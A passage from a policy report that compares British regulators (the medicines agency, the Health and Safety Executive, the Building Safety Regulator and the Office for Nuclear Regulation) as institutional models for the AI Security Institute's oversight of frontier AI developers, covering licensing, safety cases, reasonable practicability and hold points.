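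The Cabinet Office has more power over other departments than DSIT does. Ball cites the Government Digital Service, which moved public services online after 2011 and relied on the Cabinet Office's power to overcome reluctant departments. A commentator quoted by SC Media UK expected AISI to gain more direct influence over decisions across government in the same way. This matters most for AISI's work on the state's own defences and less for developers, who have no more legal obligation to the Cabinet Office than they had to DSIT.

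Moving units between departments can also disrupt their work. Ministers moved the digital service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, and Onwurah's committee later found that the change had caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Peers made a similar complaint about the 2026 reorganisation. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* reported that one told ministers "12 months is an eternity in AI". AISI's access to developers suffered in September because of Washington's request, not the move.

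Responsibility for AI is now harder to trace than it was under DSIT. Ball judged AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement and doubted how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. Ministers told MPs in September, more than seven weeks after DSIT's abolition, that it was still not settled where some of its former functions would go. AISI's own place is clear, but the policies its findings should influence are spread across several departments. The Cabinet Office is well placed to coordinate them provided the Prime Minister stays interested, whereas DSIT's ministers had to take an interest in technology because it was their whole brief.

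The new structure would also complicate any Act modelled on takeover screening. Narayan attends Cabinet but is a minister of state, not a secretary of state. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, is the political head of the office that houses AISI. If an Act gave "the Secretary of State" the power to stop a launch, Narayan would presumably take the decision on Haigh's behalf. A developer could then challenge the order on the ground that succeeded in Gerry Adams's case, unless the Act let any minister in the department sign.

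## An executive agency: the medicines regulator (MHRA)

The health secretary has the legal power to decide which medicines companies may sell, but staff of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an executive agency formed in 2003, normally make these decisions in the minister's name. The MHRA's record is good evidence of whether expert judgements about companies' products can stay free of politics when no Act separates the experts from the minister.

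### A regulator that is legally the minister

The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 give the power to grant, suspend and revoke licences to a "licensing authority", which means the Secretary of State, Northern Ireland's health minister, or both. The MHRA has no legal personality of its own, as its framework document confirms (Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), 2024). The defendant in *Orion Corporation v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2019), a High Court case brought by a drug company, was therefore the Secretary of State. The MHRA's *Framework Agreement* (2025) with an air-conditioning firm likewise names the Secretary of State as the customer, "acting through" the agency.

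Inside the agency, the chief executive is responsible for licensing decisions. The department's permanent secretary appoints the chief executive after an open competition, while the Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive directors. The board advises on strategy and, according to MHRA's *Board Meeting Held in Public*, is not involved in decisions about particular products. In its opening statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, MHRA (2025) called itself "legally indistinguishable from the Secretary of State" but operationally independent.

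### One sleeping pill, from licence to ban

A company that wants to sell a new medicine applies with a dossier of laboratory studies, clinical trials and details of how it will make the drug. The agency's scientists check the drug's quality, whether it works, and whether its expected benefits outweigh its risks. For new or difficult drugs, they consult the Commission on Human Medicines, a committee of outside experts appointed by ministers. The licence specifies what the drug treats and at what dose, and the company must apply again to change those terms. Trials are limited in size and length, so the company must keep monitoring the drug after approval. Doctors and patients can also report suspected side effects through the agency's Yellow Card scheme.

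The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Upjohn Ltd v The Licensing Authority established by the Medicines Act 1968* (1999) sets out the history of triazolam, a sleeping pill that Upjohn sold as Halcion. Britain licensed the drug in September 1978. In July 1991 the Medicines Control Agency, the MHRA's predecessor, learned from a newspaper article that a woman had killed her mother while under the drug's influence. The agency consulted the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which provisionally favoured revoking the licences. In October the agency told Upjohn that the licensing authority was suspending them, and the suspension lasted until 1993.

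Upjohn put its case to two more groups of experts. The Medicines Commission, another advisory body, heard the company in May 1992 and recommended revoking only the licence for the higher dose (Hansard (1993)). A specially appointed panel then concluded the benefits outweighed the risks at both doses. A European committee had also opposed a complete ban. On 9 June 1993 the licensing authority revoked all the licences anyway and gave detailed reasons for rejecting the panel's conclusions. A health minister told MPs that the authority had to take the experts' reports into account but did not have to follow them (Hansard (1993)).

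Upjohn sued, arguing that a court should decide for itself whether the ban was correct. The European Court of Justice held in 1999 that European law did not require this. National judges could check whether the authority had acted lawfully without replacing its assessment of the science with their own, and a company with new evidence could apply for a new licence.

The Commission on Human Medicines replaced both British committees in 2005. A company facing refusal or revocation on safety grounds can still argue its case before the experts, and then before someone the licensing authority appoints from outside.

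### What protects the science

The law names who makes a licensing decision and limits the reasons for it. European rules at the time of the triazolam case allowed a licence to be revoked only on listed grounds, such as harm in normal use or lack of effect, and British regulations still use grounds of this kind. A minister therefore cannot lawfully refuse a licence because the applicant is foreign or to benefit a British rival.

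Expert advice makes it harder for a minister to hide a political decision. A minister who rejects the advice has a written opinion to argue against, and the company can ask a court whether the minister's reasons were lawful. But the triazolam case shows that the licensing authority can overrule several groups of experts if it explains its decision. The authority was more cautious than most of its advisers in that case, but with lawful reasons it could also have rejected advice to ban a drug.

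The licensing authority also publishes a report explaining its assessment of each new medicine, with commercially confidential details removed, so doctors and journalists would notice if a decision contradicted the assessment. The framework document lets the agency state its scientific judgement publicly, and it can speak to journalists about technical matters without prior approval.

Everything else depends on convention. The framework document promises the agency "operational autonomy in its regulatory decisions", but also says the document itself conveys no legal powers. If a minister insisted on deciding a case personally and the agency's scientists disagreed, they could not take the minister to court, because the agency is legally part of the minister's department. They would have to rely on the minister's reluctance to be seen overruling them.

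### The Covid-19 vaccine

In September 2020 the agency and the health secretary set that convention aside for Covid-19 products, agreeing that these licensing decisions were exceptional and that a minister should take them on advice from the agency and the Commission on Human Medicines. On 2 December a minister approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine under a rule for temporary authorisation, as counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It was the first Covid-19 vaccine that any regulator had authorised after full-scale trials, and the first patient received it six days later.

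The government badly wanted a vaccine, so this was a hard test of whether the agency could resist pressure. The best evidence that it did is that regulators abroad reached similar decisions. The American regulator authorised the same vaccine on 11 December and the European Commission on 21 December, and the MHRA later stated in a submission that no other regulator had reached a materially different decision (MHRA, 2025). The agency saved time through "rolling review", in which its scientists assessed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete dossier. It later used the same method to authorise Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, in 37 days.

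The agency's chief executive, June Raine, also showed some independence in public. When Matt Hancock, then health secretary, attributed the speed of the approval to Brexit, Raine told reporters that the agency had used a provision of European law that still applied in Britain.

The episode is weaker evidence of what happens when ministers dislike the advice, because the minister, the agency and the Commission all agreed. The minister did not face a scientific objection to a popular vaccine.

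The agency also had to monitor the vaccines after approval. In February 2021 it received its first reports of a rare clotting disorder linked to the AstraZeneca vaccine, and it updated its guidance without withdrawing the authorisation. A separate committee, which advises on who should receive vaccines, then changed its recommendations. The agency judged whether the vaccine was acceptably safe, while the committee also considered supply and which patients most needed protection.

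The Cabinet Office, which hosts AISI, combines two similar roles, as it is responsible for both AISI and getting civil servants to use AI. An Act could require AISI to publish its assessment of a model before another team decides whether the government should use it.

### Missed harms and late decisions

The agency's worst failures involved harm that patients had reported for years. In 2020 Julia Cumberlege, a Conservative peer, published a review of three treatments: Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test; sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby during pregnancy; and pelvic mesh implants. She found that the health system had been slow to listen to the women affected and defensive when they complained. She called for a substantial overhaul of the MHRA, especially of how it handles reports of harm and regulates medical devices, and for patients to have a larger role in its work.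 Parliament created a Patient Safety Commissioner the following year.

A more independent legal form would probably not have prevented these failures, because ministers had not suppressed the warnings. The agency had a reporting scheme but did not make good enough use of patients' reports. In the triazolam case, its predecessor learned of a killing from the press. If AISI began collecting reports of dangerous behaviour by AI models, it would need a way for people outside the companies to submit them and staff to investigate them.

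Before 2021, European regulators shared the assessment of most new medicines. Brexit then required the MHRA to license them for Great Britain itself, during a pandemic and with less income from European work, and it fell behind. By 2023 some companies were waiting months for decisions on clinical trials, although the law allowed 30 days for an initial response. DHSC's *Annual accountability review minutes 2024 to 2025* record the MHRA's new chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, telling a minister that Brexit and Covid-19 had caused a difficult period but that the agency was now meeting all its statutory targets. According to a letter from one of its directors (Beach, 2026), the agency handled every national application for a medicine licence on time between April and June 2026.

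These performance figures come from the agency itself. They measure whether it made decisions on time, not whether the decisions were right, and safety problems may take years to appear.

### Pressure to support growth

Ministers can influence a regulator by setting its targets, without interfering in individual decisions. In July 2026, shortly before Keir Starmer's government ended, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals*. One goal is to decide 95% of national licence applications within 210 days. This adds little pressure, since 210 days was already the statutory time limit and the agency was meeting it.

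Another goal is to make Britain the best place to develop and launch AI for healthcare. The agency will measure success by how many AI medical devices reach the British market, so rejecting an unsafe device reduces the count. The goals do not change the legal tests for approving a product, but they could affect which work gets staff and how willing managers are to delay a decision.

The agency's role in AI may soon grow. According to MHRA, in September 2026 the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would allow a future licensing system for medical devices, including software and AI. Companies selling devices through the domestic route could then need a licence from the agency instead of relying on assessments by outside bodies. If AISI also gained powers over frontier models, a company selling a medical product built on one might have to deal with both MHRA and AISI.

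### A model is not a medicine

A licensing system for frontier AI could copy the stages of medicines regulation. Britain has no compulsory equivalent of any of these stages for frontier models.

| Medicine | Closest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Application for a licence | Notice that a developer plans to release a model |
| Dossier of trials and manufacturing data | The developer's test results, a description of its safeguards, and access to the model |
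| Licence for a stated use and dose | Permission to release, with conditions such as limits on who can use certain abilities |
| Application to vary the licence | Approval of a major update |
| Yellow Card reports and company monitoring | Reports of misuse and dangerous behaviour from developers and users |
| Suspension or revocation | An order to restrict or withdraw the model |

The most useful feature of the MHRA to copy would be the burden of proof. Drug companies give the regulator their data because they cannot legally sell a medicine without a licence, whereas AISI depends on developers agreeing to give it access. If releasing a model in Britain required a licence, a developer that refused access would delay its own launch. In September 2026 this would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to resist Washington's request to withhold new models, though perhaps not a strong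 enough one.

The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. A clinical trial has an endpoint, an outcome chosen in advance, such as whether patients survive for five years. AI testers have no agreed equivalent. They can compare how well novices plan a simulated attack with and without a model's help, which resembles a clinical trial, but they cannot let anyone carry out a real attack to see whether the results hold. They may also fail to draw out dangerous abilities that a model has. Without an accepted level of test performance to cite, a regulator could struggle to justify a refusal in court.

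Regulators can also weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks because they know what it is for and who will take it. An epilepsy patient, for example, may reasonably accept a risk of side effects in return for fewer seizures. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the people it could harm are often not its users. If a criminal uses a model to take down a hospital's computers, the hospital gets nothing in return, however useful the model is to others.

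Medicines also stay the same after approval, because every tablet must match the product the agency assessed and the manufacturer needs permission for significant changes. AI developers, however, often update their models, and a new tool or a weaker safeguard can make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself. A licence would have to specify which changes needed a new assessment. Assessing every update would overwhelm AISI, but assessing only new models would miss some of the changes that matter most.

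Withdrawal would also be harder to enforce for models than for medicines. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Refusing a licence keeps a medicine out of British pharmacies, but it would not stop someone abroad from using an unlicensed model to attack a British company.

Rolling review would be the easiest part of medicines regulation to transfer to AI. AISI could test successive versions of a model during development, leaving only a final check before release.

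### What agency status would add

Most of the protection for the MHRA's decisions comes from medicines law, not from its status as an agency. Civil servants in a division of the health department assessed triazolam in 1978, and an executive agency handled its suspension in 1991. Ministers were the licensing authority under the same Act both times. Parliament could likewise keep AISI as a directorate in the Cabinet Office and still give it a list of permitted reasons for restricting a model, a statutory committee of experts and a duty to publish its assessments.

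Turning AISI into an agency would still bring practical benefits besides separate accounts and a framework document. The MHRA's chief executive has an unrestricted right to raise concerns with the Secretary of State, and AISI's chief executive could have the same right to raise them with the Prime Minister. Ministers could also publish minutes of an annual meeting with AISI, as the health department does with the MHRA, which would let MPs see what ministers were asking it to do.

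However, agency status alone would give AISI no power over developers and would leave ministers in control. The MHRA's framework document allows the Secretary of State to intervene if the agency is significantly failing in its functions, and to arrange for another body to help carry them out if the agency does not comply. Agency status would not secure AISI's existence either, since ministers closed Public Health England, another of the health department's agencies, in 2021 without an Act to abolish it.

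## A regulator for hazards of every kind: the Health and Safety Executive

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, rarely approves anything in advance, unlike the MHRA, which decides whether each medicine can go on sale. Parliament made employers responsible for controlling the risks they create, and HSE checks whether they have done enough. The same basic duty covers farms, building sites and oil platforms, which makes it an obvious candidate for regulating AI, whose dangers nobody can list in advance.

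The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 created a Commission and an Executive, which merged in 2008 to form today's HSE. HSE is a body corporate, so unlike the MHRA it has legal personality and holds powers in its own name. But it acts on behalf of the Crown and its staff are civil servants, an arrangement that the Cabinet Office no longer wants for new bodies.

The Secretary of State appoints HSE's chair and most of its board. The minister chooses three members after consulting employers' organisations, three after consulting employees' organisations and one after consulting local authorities. The board appoints the chief executive and other staff, but needs the minister's consent for these appointments and for the number of people it employs.

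Under the 1974 Act, only HSE's staff, not its board members, can decide whether to enforce the law in a particular case, so a board member nominated by employers has no vote on whether to prosecute a competitor. Ministers cannot direct HSE on individual cases either. A similar rule would let AISI's board include people from AI companies, who know the technology, without giving them a say in decisions about a rival's model.

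### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Every employer must protect the health and safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act imposes a similar duty towards other people the business may put at risk, such as a factory's neighbours.

The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and can reject a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that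 could kill 150 people is not.

Harder cases may need arithmetic. A draft HSE checklist, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), preserved by an association of pipeline operators, shows the method. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000. Suppose a chemical plant will run for another 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. Ignoring injuries and any discount for future years, the value of removing that risk is:

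20 deaths × £2,264,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 years = £11,320

If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to £113,200 to remove the risk. It would have to buy a £100,000 safeguard that did so, but could refuse one costing £200,000.

The choice of ten is a judgement. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. As a rule of thumb, HSE's nuclear specialists started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

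Some risks are too high to be justified by this comparison. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) sets out HSE's limits. An activity is unacceptable, except for exceptional reasons, if the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. If the risk is below 1 in a million, following good practice is usually enough.

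### Codes, inspectors and notices

Most employers never do this calculation, because HSE first asks whether they follow recognised good practice. HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An employer can use a different method if it shows that the method works at least as well.

Ministers can add binding regulations on particular hazards. HSE can issue approved codes of practice with the minister's consent. An employer that is prosecuted and did not follow a relevant code must show that it met the law some other way. Ordinary guidance is optional, and HSE can update it without going to Parliament.

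Inspectors can enter workplaces and demand documents. They can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing a breach, or a prohibition notice, which can immediately stop an activity that risks serious injury. An employer can appeal to a tribunal, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force during the appeal.

Breaking the general duties is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In court, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A minister defended this rule in 1975, arguing that defendants should already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). A 2002 Court of Appeal decision appears to have settled conflicting rulings on the point, according to the law firm CMS in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

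More than 650 people a year died at work when Parliament passed the Act, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes. The figure for 2025/26 was 126, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Act probably accounts for some of the fall, but far fewer people now work in mines and heavy industry.

### Safety cases

HSE demands more of operators where one accident could kill many people. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The government then required operators of offshore installations to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough to run.

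An operator would, for example, estimate how likely a gas leak is and how many people it could kill. It would then describe the detectors, shut-off valves, fire walls and evacuation plans, and explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable. HSE's specialists work with an environmental regulator to question the assumptions, and the installation cannot operate until the regulators accept the case. Inspectors later check that the installation matches the case, which the operator must revise after major changes. In 2025–26 HSE regulated over 340 offshore installations.

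Large chemical sites submit similar safety reports. Operators of dangerous pipelines must also write a document that identifies the hazards, evaluates the risks and shows that their safety management is adequate.

Preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator therefore needs specialists who can find flaws in a persuasive safety case written by people who know the technology better than they do.

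### What a developer would have to prove

Parliament could require AI developers to reduce the risks from their models so far as is reasonably practicable. Such a duty would not go out of date with each new model. A law written around chatbots might have missed AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, but a general duty would cover both.

The burden of proof would also help AISI, which would not have to work out, from outside the company, what the developer should have done. If a model helped a criminal to shut down a hospital's computers, prosecutors would have to show that the developer had exposed patients to a risk. The developer would then have to prove that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable. Before release, the developer could submit a safety case for AISI to assess. AISI has already published research on how to write them for frontier AI.

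The existing Act covers only part of this. HSE's board heard in January 2026 that employers must already manage the risks of AI in their workplaces (HSE (2026)). That would apply to a warehouse whose AI-controlled truck hits a worker. The Act's duty to the public might apply to some developers, but HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* says that the risk must arise from the conduct of the employer's business, and that control over the activity matters a great deal. A developer would argue that it did not control the criminal. The Act does not cover stolen savings or a manipulated election, because neither is a risk to health or safety. British inspectors also cannot enter an office in California.

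### Unknown odds and missing safeguards

The cost test depends heavily on the probability. If the chance of an explosion in the example were 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the spending limit would rise from £113,200 to £11.3 million. Chemical engineers have decades of records on leaks and equipment failures, but often only limited information about major accidents. No such records exist for attacks using a new AI model, and their likelihood depends on what attackers decide to do.

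Under HSE's approach, an operator that cannot estimate a measure's benefit with enough certainty should apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify doing nothing. But the principle does not determine how much a developer should spend or how long it should wait.

Waiting could be the largest cost. HSE's draft checklist lets a company include permanently lost production in the costs of a safety measure. Suppose another month of testing would permanently lose a developer £500 million in sales. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to wait only if the testing prevented at least £50 million of expected harm, or about 22 deaths at HSE's value for preventing a death. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 22,000 people would meet that threshold, but AISI would struggle to show that the chance was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

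Reasonable practicability also assumes that adequate safeguards exist. In their November letter, AISI's directors could not promise that such safeguards would exist for much more capable systems. A developer could adopt every known technique, satisfy the duty and still release a very dangerous model. HSE's upper limits on risk could in principle prevent this, but applying them also requires an estimate of probability. Parliament could deal with this uncertainty by banning release unless the developer shows that the risk is below a set limit. A developer that could not estimate the risk would then be unable to release the model.

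HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard just because a few organisations have adopted it, but to wait until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. This would be a problem in frontier AI, where the industry consists of a few companies and their safeguards may change several times a year. An AI regulator would need to recognise new practices within months. By contrast, HSE published its guidelines on reasonable practicability for inspectors in 2001, made minor updates in 2003 and was still reviewing them in June 2025 (HSE (2025)).

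### Adding building safety to HSE

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people after flames spread through its cladding. The government set up the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) inside HSE in 2021 to oversee tall residential buildings in England. It now covers around 12,500 of them. From October 2023 anyone building or substantially altering one needed the BSR's approval before starting work, a stage known as "gateway 2". By law the BSR had 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks to decide on work to an existing one.

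The BSR regularly missed these limits, leaving builders waiting for months. At HSE's 2025 annual meeting, officials blamed a shortage of inspectors and poor applications, according to WorkNest's *HSE's 2025 agenda*. On 27 January 2026 the government moved the BSR out of HSE and into a new non-departmental public body under the housing ministry. The delays were one reason for the move. Housing Today's *New body under MHCLG 'first step towards single construction regulator'* reported that ministers also wanted clearer accountability, more focus on the BSR's work and a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended.

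The move did not end the delays. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reported signs of progress in June, with decisions in 12 weeks on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes. But by October approvals were taking 33 weeks, according to *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026). That is four times the limit for replacing cladding on an existing building. *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* (Simmons, 2026) argues that the delays also raise insurers' costs, because residents of damaged buildings need temporary homes for longer.

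The queue continued after the BSR left HSE, so HSE was probably not its main cause. Nobody could start work without the BSR's approval, but it had too few specialists to run such a system, and many applicants did not know how to prove that their plans were safe. An AI regulator with a compulsory approval stage could develop the same kind of queue under any legal form, and ministers would soon face pressure to let models through.

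AISI would have an advantage over the BSR because it would bring its own specialists. HSE could supply what AISI lacks, including inspectors and lawyers with long experience of taking companies to court. But AISI would have to compete with factories, farms and oil platforms for HSE leaders' attention, and it would lose its place beside the Prime Minister's advisers. If ministers later decided that AI needed its own regulator, as they did for building safety, AISI would have to move again.

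Parliament could use HSE's methods without making HSE the host. It could put a duty on developers and have AISI assess their safety cases. Nuclear safety inspectors similarly kept the test of reasonable practicability when they moved from HSE to a separate regulator in 2014.

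## A regulator for one industry: the Office for Nuclear Regulation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites, separated from HSE in stages. Its inspectors were a directorate of HSE until 2011, then an agency inside HSE. ONR has been a statutory corporation with its own legal powers since April 2014. AISI could leave the Cabinet Office by a similar route.

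### From directorate to corporation

The main reason for the change was a shortage of inspectors, as the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) explained in *Creation of the Statutory Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)* (2011). Interest in nuclear power had faded since the 1980s, so fewer people trained in the subject, but by 2008 the government wanted new power stations. A new inspector needed four years to become competent. Ministers approved large pay rises in 2007 and 2008–09. These attracted many recruits but did not fill every vacancy.

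The shortage cost the industry money because some reactors could not restart after a shutdown without the regulator's permission. One company estimated that delays cost between £0.5 million and £1.25 million a day for a single reactor.

In December 2008 Tim Stone, who had reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, recommended giving the regulator its own governing body and more control over its money and staff. The Labour government drafted an order to create a separate body, but ran out of parliamentary time before the 2010 election. The coalition government revived the plan, and on 8 February 2011 Grayling (2011), a work and pensions minister, promised legislation for an independent regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation opened as an agency on 1 April 2011, before the legislation was passed.

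Ministers had already rejected an agency as a lasting solution because it could not hold legal powers. The Secretary of State delegated some powers to HSE, which passed them on to the agency, and DECC thought this arrangement made it unclear who was responsible. The agency also needed approval from elsewhere in government to recruit specialists. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Britain's chief nuclear inspector recommended that the new law make the regulator visibly independent of organisations that promote nuclear energy.

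A minister used the Energy Act 2013 to launch the Office for Nuclear Regulation as a corporation on 1 April 2014, according to a statement in Parallel Parliament (2014).

| | Directorate of HSE, to March 2011 | Agency of HSE, 2011 to 2014 | Corporation, from April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the powers | HSE or the Secretary of State | HSE or the Secretary of State | The ONR |
| Staff | Civil servants | Civil servants | The ONR's own employees |
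| Pay | Civil service rules, with special rises | Civil service rules | Set by the ONR within government guidelines |
| Board | HSE's | Its own, with no basis in law | Its own, required by the Act |

The process took more than five years from Stone's review. The ONR's first chair, Nick Baldwin, called it long and challenging in World Nuclear News' *ONR's new role comes at crucial time for UK industry*, but thought the agency had used the time well to build the new organisation. In a 2014 interview in Process Engineering's *Nuclear power*, he said that inspectors would use more of their enforcement powers instead of relying on major prosecutions.

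The new legal form did not permanently solve the pay problem. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government acknowledged that pay for specialist regulators had not kept pace with the skill the work requires.

### What a staged route would give AISI

The ONR's history shows that a government can build an organisation before Parliament has time to pass a bill. The Cabinet Office could make AISI an executive agency, appoint a board and let it run its own accounts and recruitment. An Act could then make it a separate body without a long interruption to its testing. If the bill fell, as the 2010 order did, AISI would still be a working agency.

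However, whichever body the nuclear inspectors worked for, they had strong legal powers and nobody could run a reactor without a licence. The 2013 Act mostly changed who held those powers, but AISI has no such powers to transfer.

The nuclear companies, which paid most of the regulator's costs through fees, also had a reason to support the change, since they would lose fewer days of electricity sales with a better-staffed regulator. AI developers do not wait for AISI's permission, so they would gain little from making it faster. Without pressure from industry, a temporary agency could easily become permanent.

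DECC expected the ONR to cost about £13 million a year more to run as a corporation outside government than as an agency within it. Most of that was for extra staff, but £4.2 million was VAT that the ONR could no longer reclaim once it left the Crown. AISI could face a similar VAT bill unless the Treasury arranged a refund.

### Licences, conditions and a chief inspector

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence to build or operate a nuclear power station. The ONR attaches the same 36 conditions to every licence. Many of them require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for matters such as training staff or handling radioactive waste, and to follow those arrangements. The company decides how to do the work, and the ONR can enforce the company's own rules against it. Another condition lets the ONR order a plant to shut down.

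The company must also write a safety case, as oil platform operators do. The Energy Act made chief nuclear inspector a statutory post with a seat on the ONR's board, which guarantees that a technical expert helps run the organisation. Mike Finnerty currently holds that post and is also chief executive.

A company with a site licence still needs separate permission to start building. The chief inspector said so when the ONR licensed Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset, in November 2012, according to The Independent's *EDF wins site licence to build first new nuclear power station in 25 years*. The first consent for safety-related concrete came in March 2017, when ONR (2017) said it had set "hold points" to keep control of each stage until the station starts operating.

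### One hold point: installing a reactor vessel

ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) describes how the regulator decided whether the company building Hinkley Point C could install the station's first reactor pressure vessel. The vessel is a steel container, about 13 metres long and weighing almost 500 tonnes, that holds the nuclear fuel. The station's safety case cannot allow for the vessel's failure, so the company has to prove that it is sound.

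1. The company, a subsidiary of the French energy group EDF, divided construction into stages with hold points between them. At each one it had to check that it was ready to go on. The ONR chose some hold points at which the company would also need the regulator's consent.
2. The vessel left its French factory in November 2022 with 20 questions still open. Inspectors also knew of quality failings at the factory and irregular records at a Japanese company that had made steel parts for nuclear use. In July 2023 the ONR told the company that it would need consent before installing the vessel.
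3. The company gathered its evidence. An internal panel, a team that acts as the company's own regulator and a nuclear safety committee all reviewed it. The committee was content by September 2024.
4. The company applied for consent. The ONR's specialists found that six of the 20 questions were still open, but that none of them affected installation, and allowed the company to settle them before later tests.
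5. Another inspector checked that the site and its staff were ready for the lift, and a security specialist checked the security arrangements.
6. The ONR's project inspector recommended consent, which the regulator gave in a legal document called a licence instrument. ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024) announced the decision that December, and the full reasons followed in 2025.

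The ONR did not think the lift posed much nuclear risk, and it would probably not have required formal consent for the lift alone. It wanted answers about the vessel's quality and wanted to publish its reasons for trusting such an important part.

An AI regulator could use hold points in the same way. The steps might be the end of training, use by the developer's own staff, limited release and general release, and AISI could choose which of them needed its consent. A hold point before internal use would come early enough to address dangers that arise while the developer is using a model privately, whereas a licence to sell the model would come too late. AISI could also shorten delays by letting a project continue while minor questions remained open, as the ONR does.

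### Few companies, scarce experts and secret information

Nuclear power, like frontier AI, has few companies. When DECC planned the corporation, 17 companies operated Britain's 38 licensed sites. A regulator of so few companies can learn in detail how each one works, which HSE cannot do for every farm and building site. But the regulator's staff may grow too close to the people they inspect, particularly if they expect to work for them later.

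That risk is hard to avoid because both industries depend on a small pool of experts. The government now wants more secondments between nuclear companies, regulators and the rest of the public sector. AISI needs people who understand how developers build models, and many of them work for the developers. Rules on staff's outside interests and moves to regulated companies would therefore matter as much as the institute's legal form.

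The ONR, like AISI, needs secret information. It oversees security at civil nuclear sites, and a special regime protects sensitive nuclear information. The ONR does this work from outside the civil service, which weakens the argument that AISI must stay in a department to work with classified material. However, AISI may need closer help from the intelligence agencies than the ONR does, because it tests for attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

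### A licence that belongs to a place

The greatest difference between nuclear and AI regulation is that a nuclear licence covers a site. A company cannot secretly move a reactor vessel, and inspectors can visit the building that houses it, but staff can copy a model's files to another country in hours. If Parliament licensed British data centres, a developer could train its next model elsewhere and still offer it to British users over the internet.

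The ONR can stop work on EDF's site in Somerset, even though EDF is French, because the company has to build there to run a power station there. The leading AI developers mostly build and run their models abroad, so a British hold point would have to depend on something they want in Britain, such as customers or government contracts.

The two industries also work at different speeds. The ONR granted consent about 17 months after telling the company that it would need it, although the company spent much of that time preparing. A frontier developer could release several models in that time, so hold points for AI would need much shorter deadlines, as would a version of takeover screening.

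### The 2025 taskforce

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gave the prime minister the findings of a taskforce on nuclear regulation led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. The taskforce called for a "radical reset" and mainly criticised overlapping regulators and too much caution.

A civil nuclear project can have as many as six regulators and a defence project eight, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a barristers' analysis. Each regulator has its own legal duties, and none is responsible for settling disagreements between them. For example, the ONR may accept a plan that the Environment Agency, which oversees radioactive waste in England, wants changed.

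In its response, the government gave an example of excessive caution. The ONR's guidance set a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation a member of the public receives from a nuclear site, less than a hundredth of the 2.6 millisieverts the average person in the UK receives each year from all sources. Ministers argued that the target led companies to pay for safety upgrades with no health benefit.

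Fingleton made 47 recommendations. The most ambitious was to create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would take the most important decisions now divided among the regulators. It would have five full-time members, with the chief nuclear inspector as chair. Until it existed, the ONR would act as lead regulator. The taskforce also wanted the ONR to absorb the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees military nuclear work. It proposed that ministers define which risks are tolerable, and that a broader test of proportionality replace the rule that companies can refuse safety measures only if the costs are "grossly disproportionate". The new test would also cover whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity altogether.

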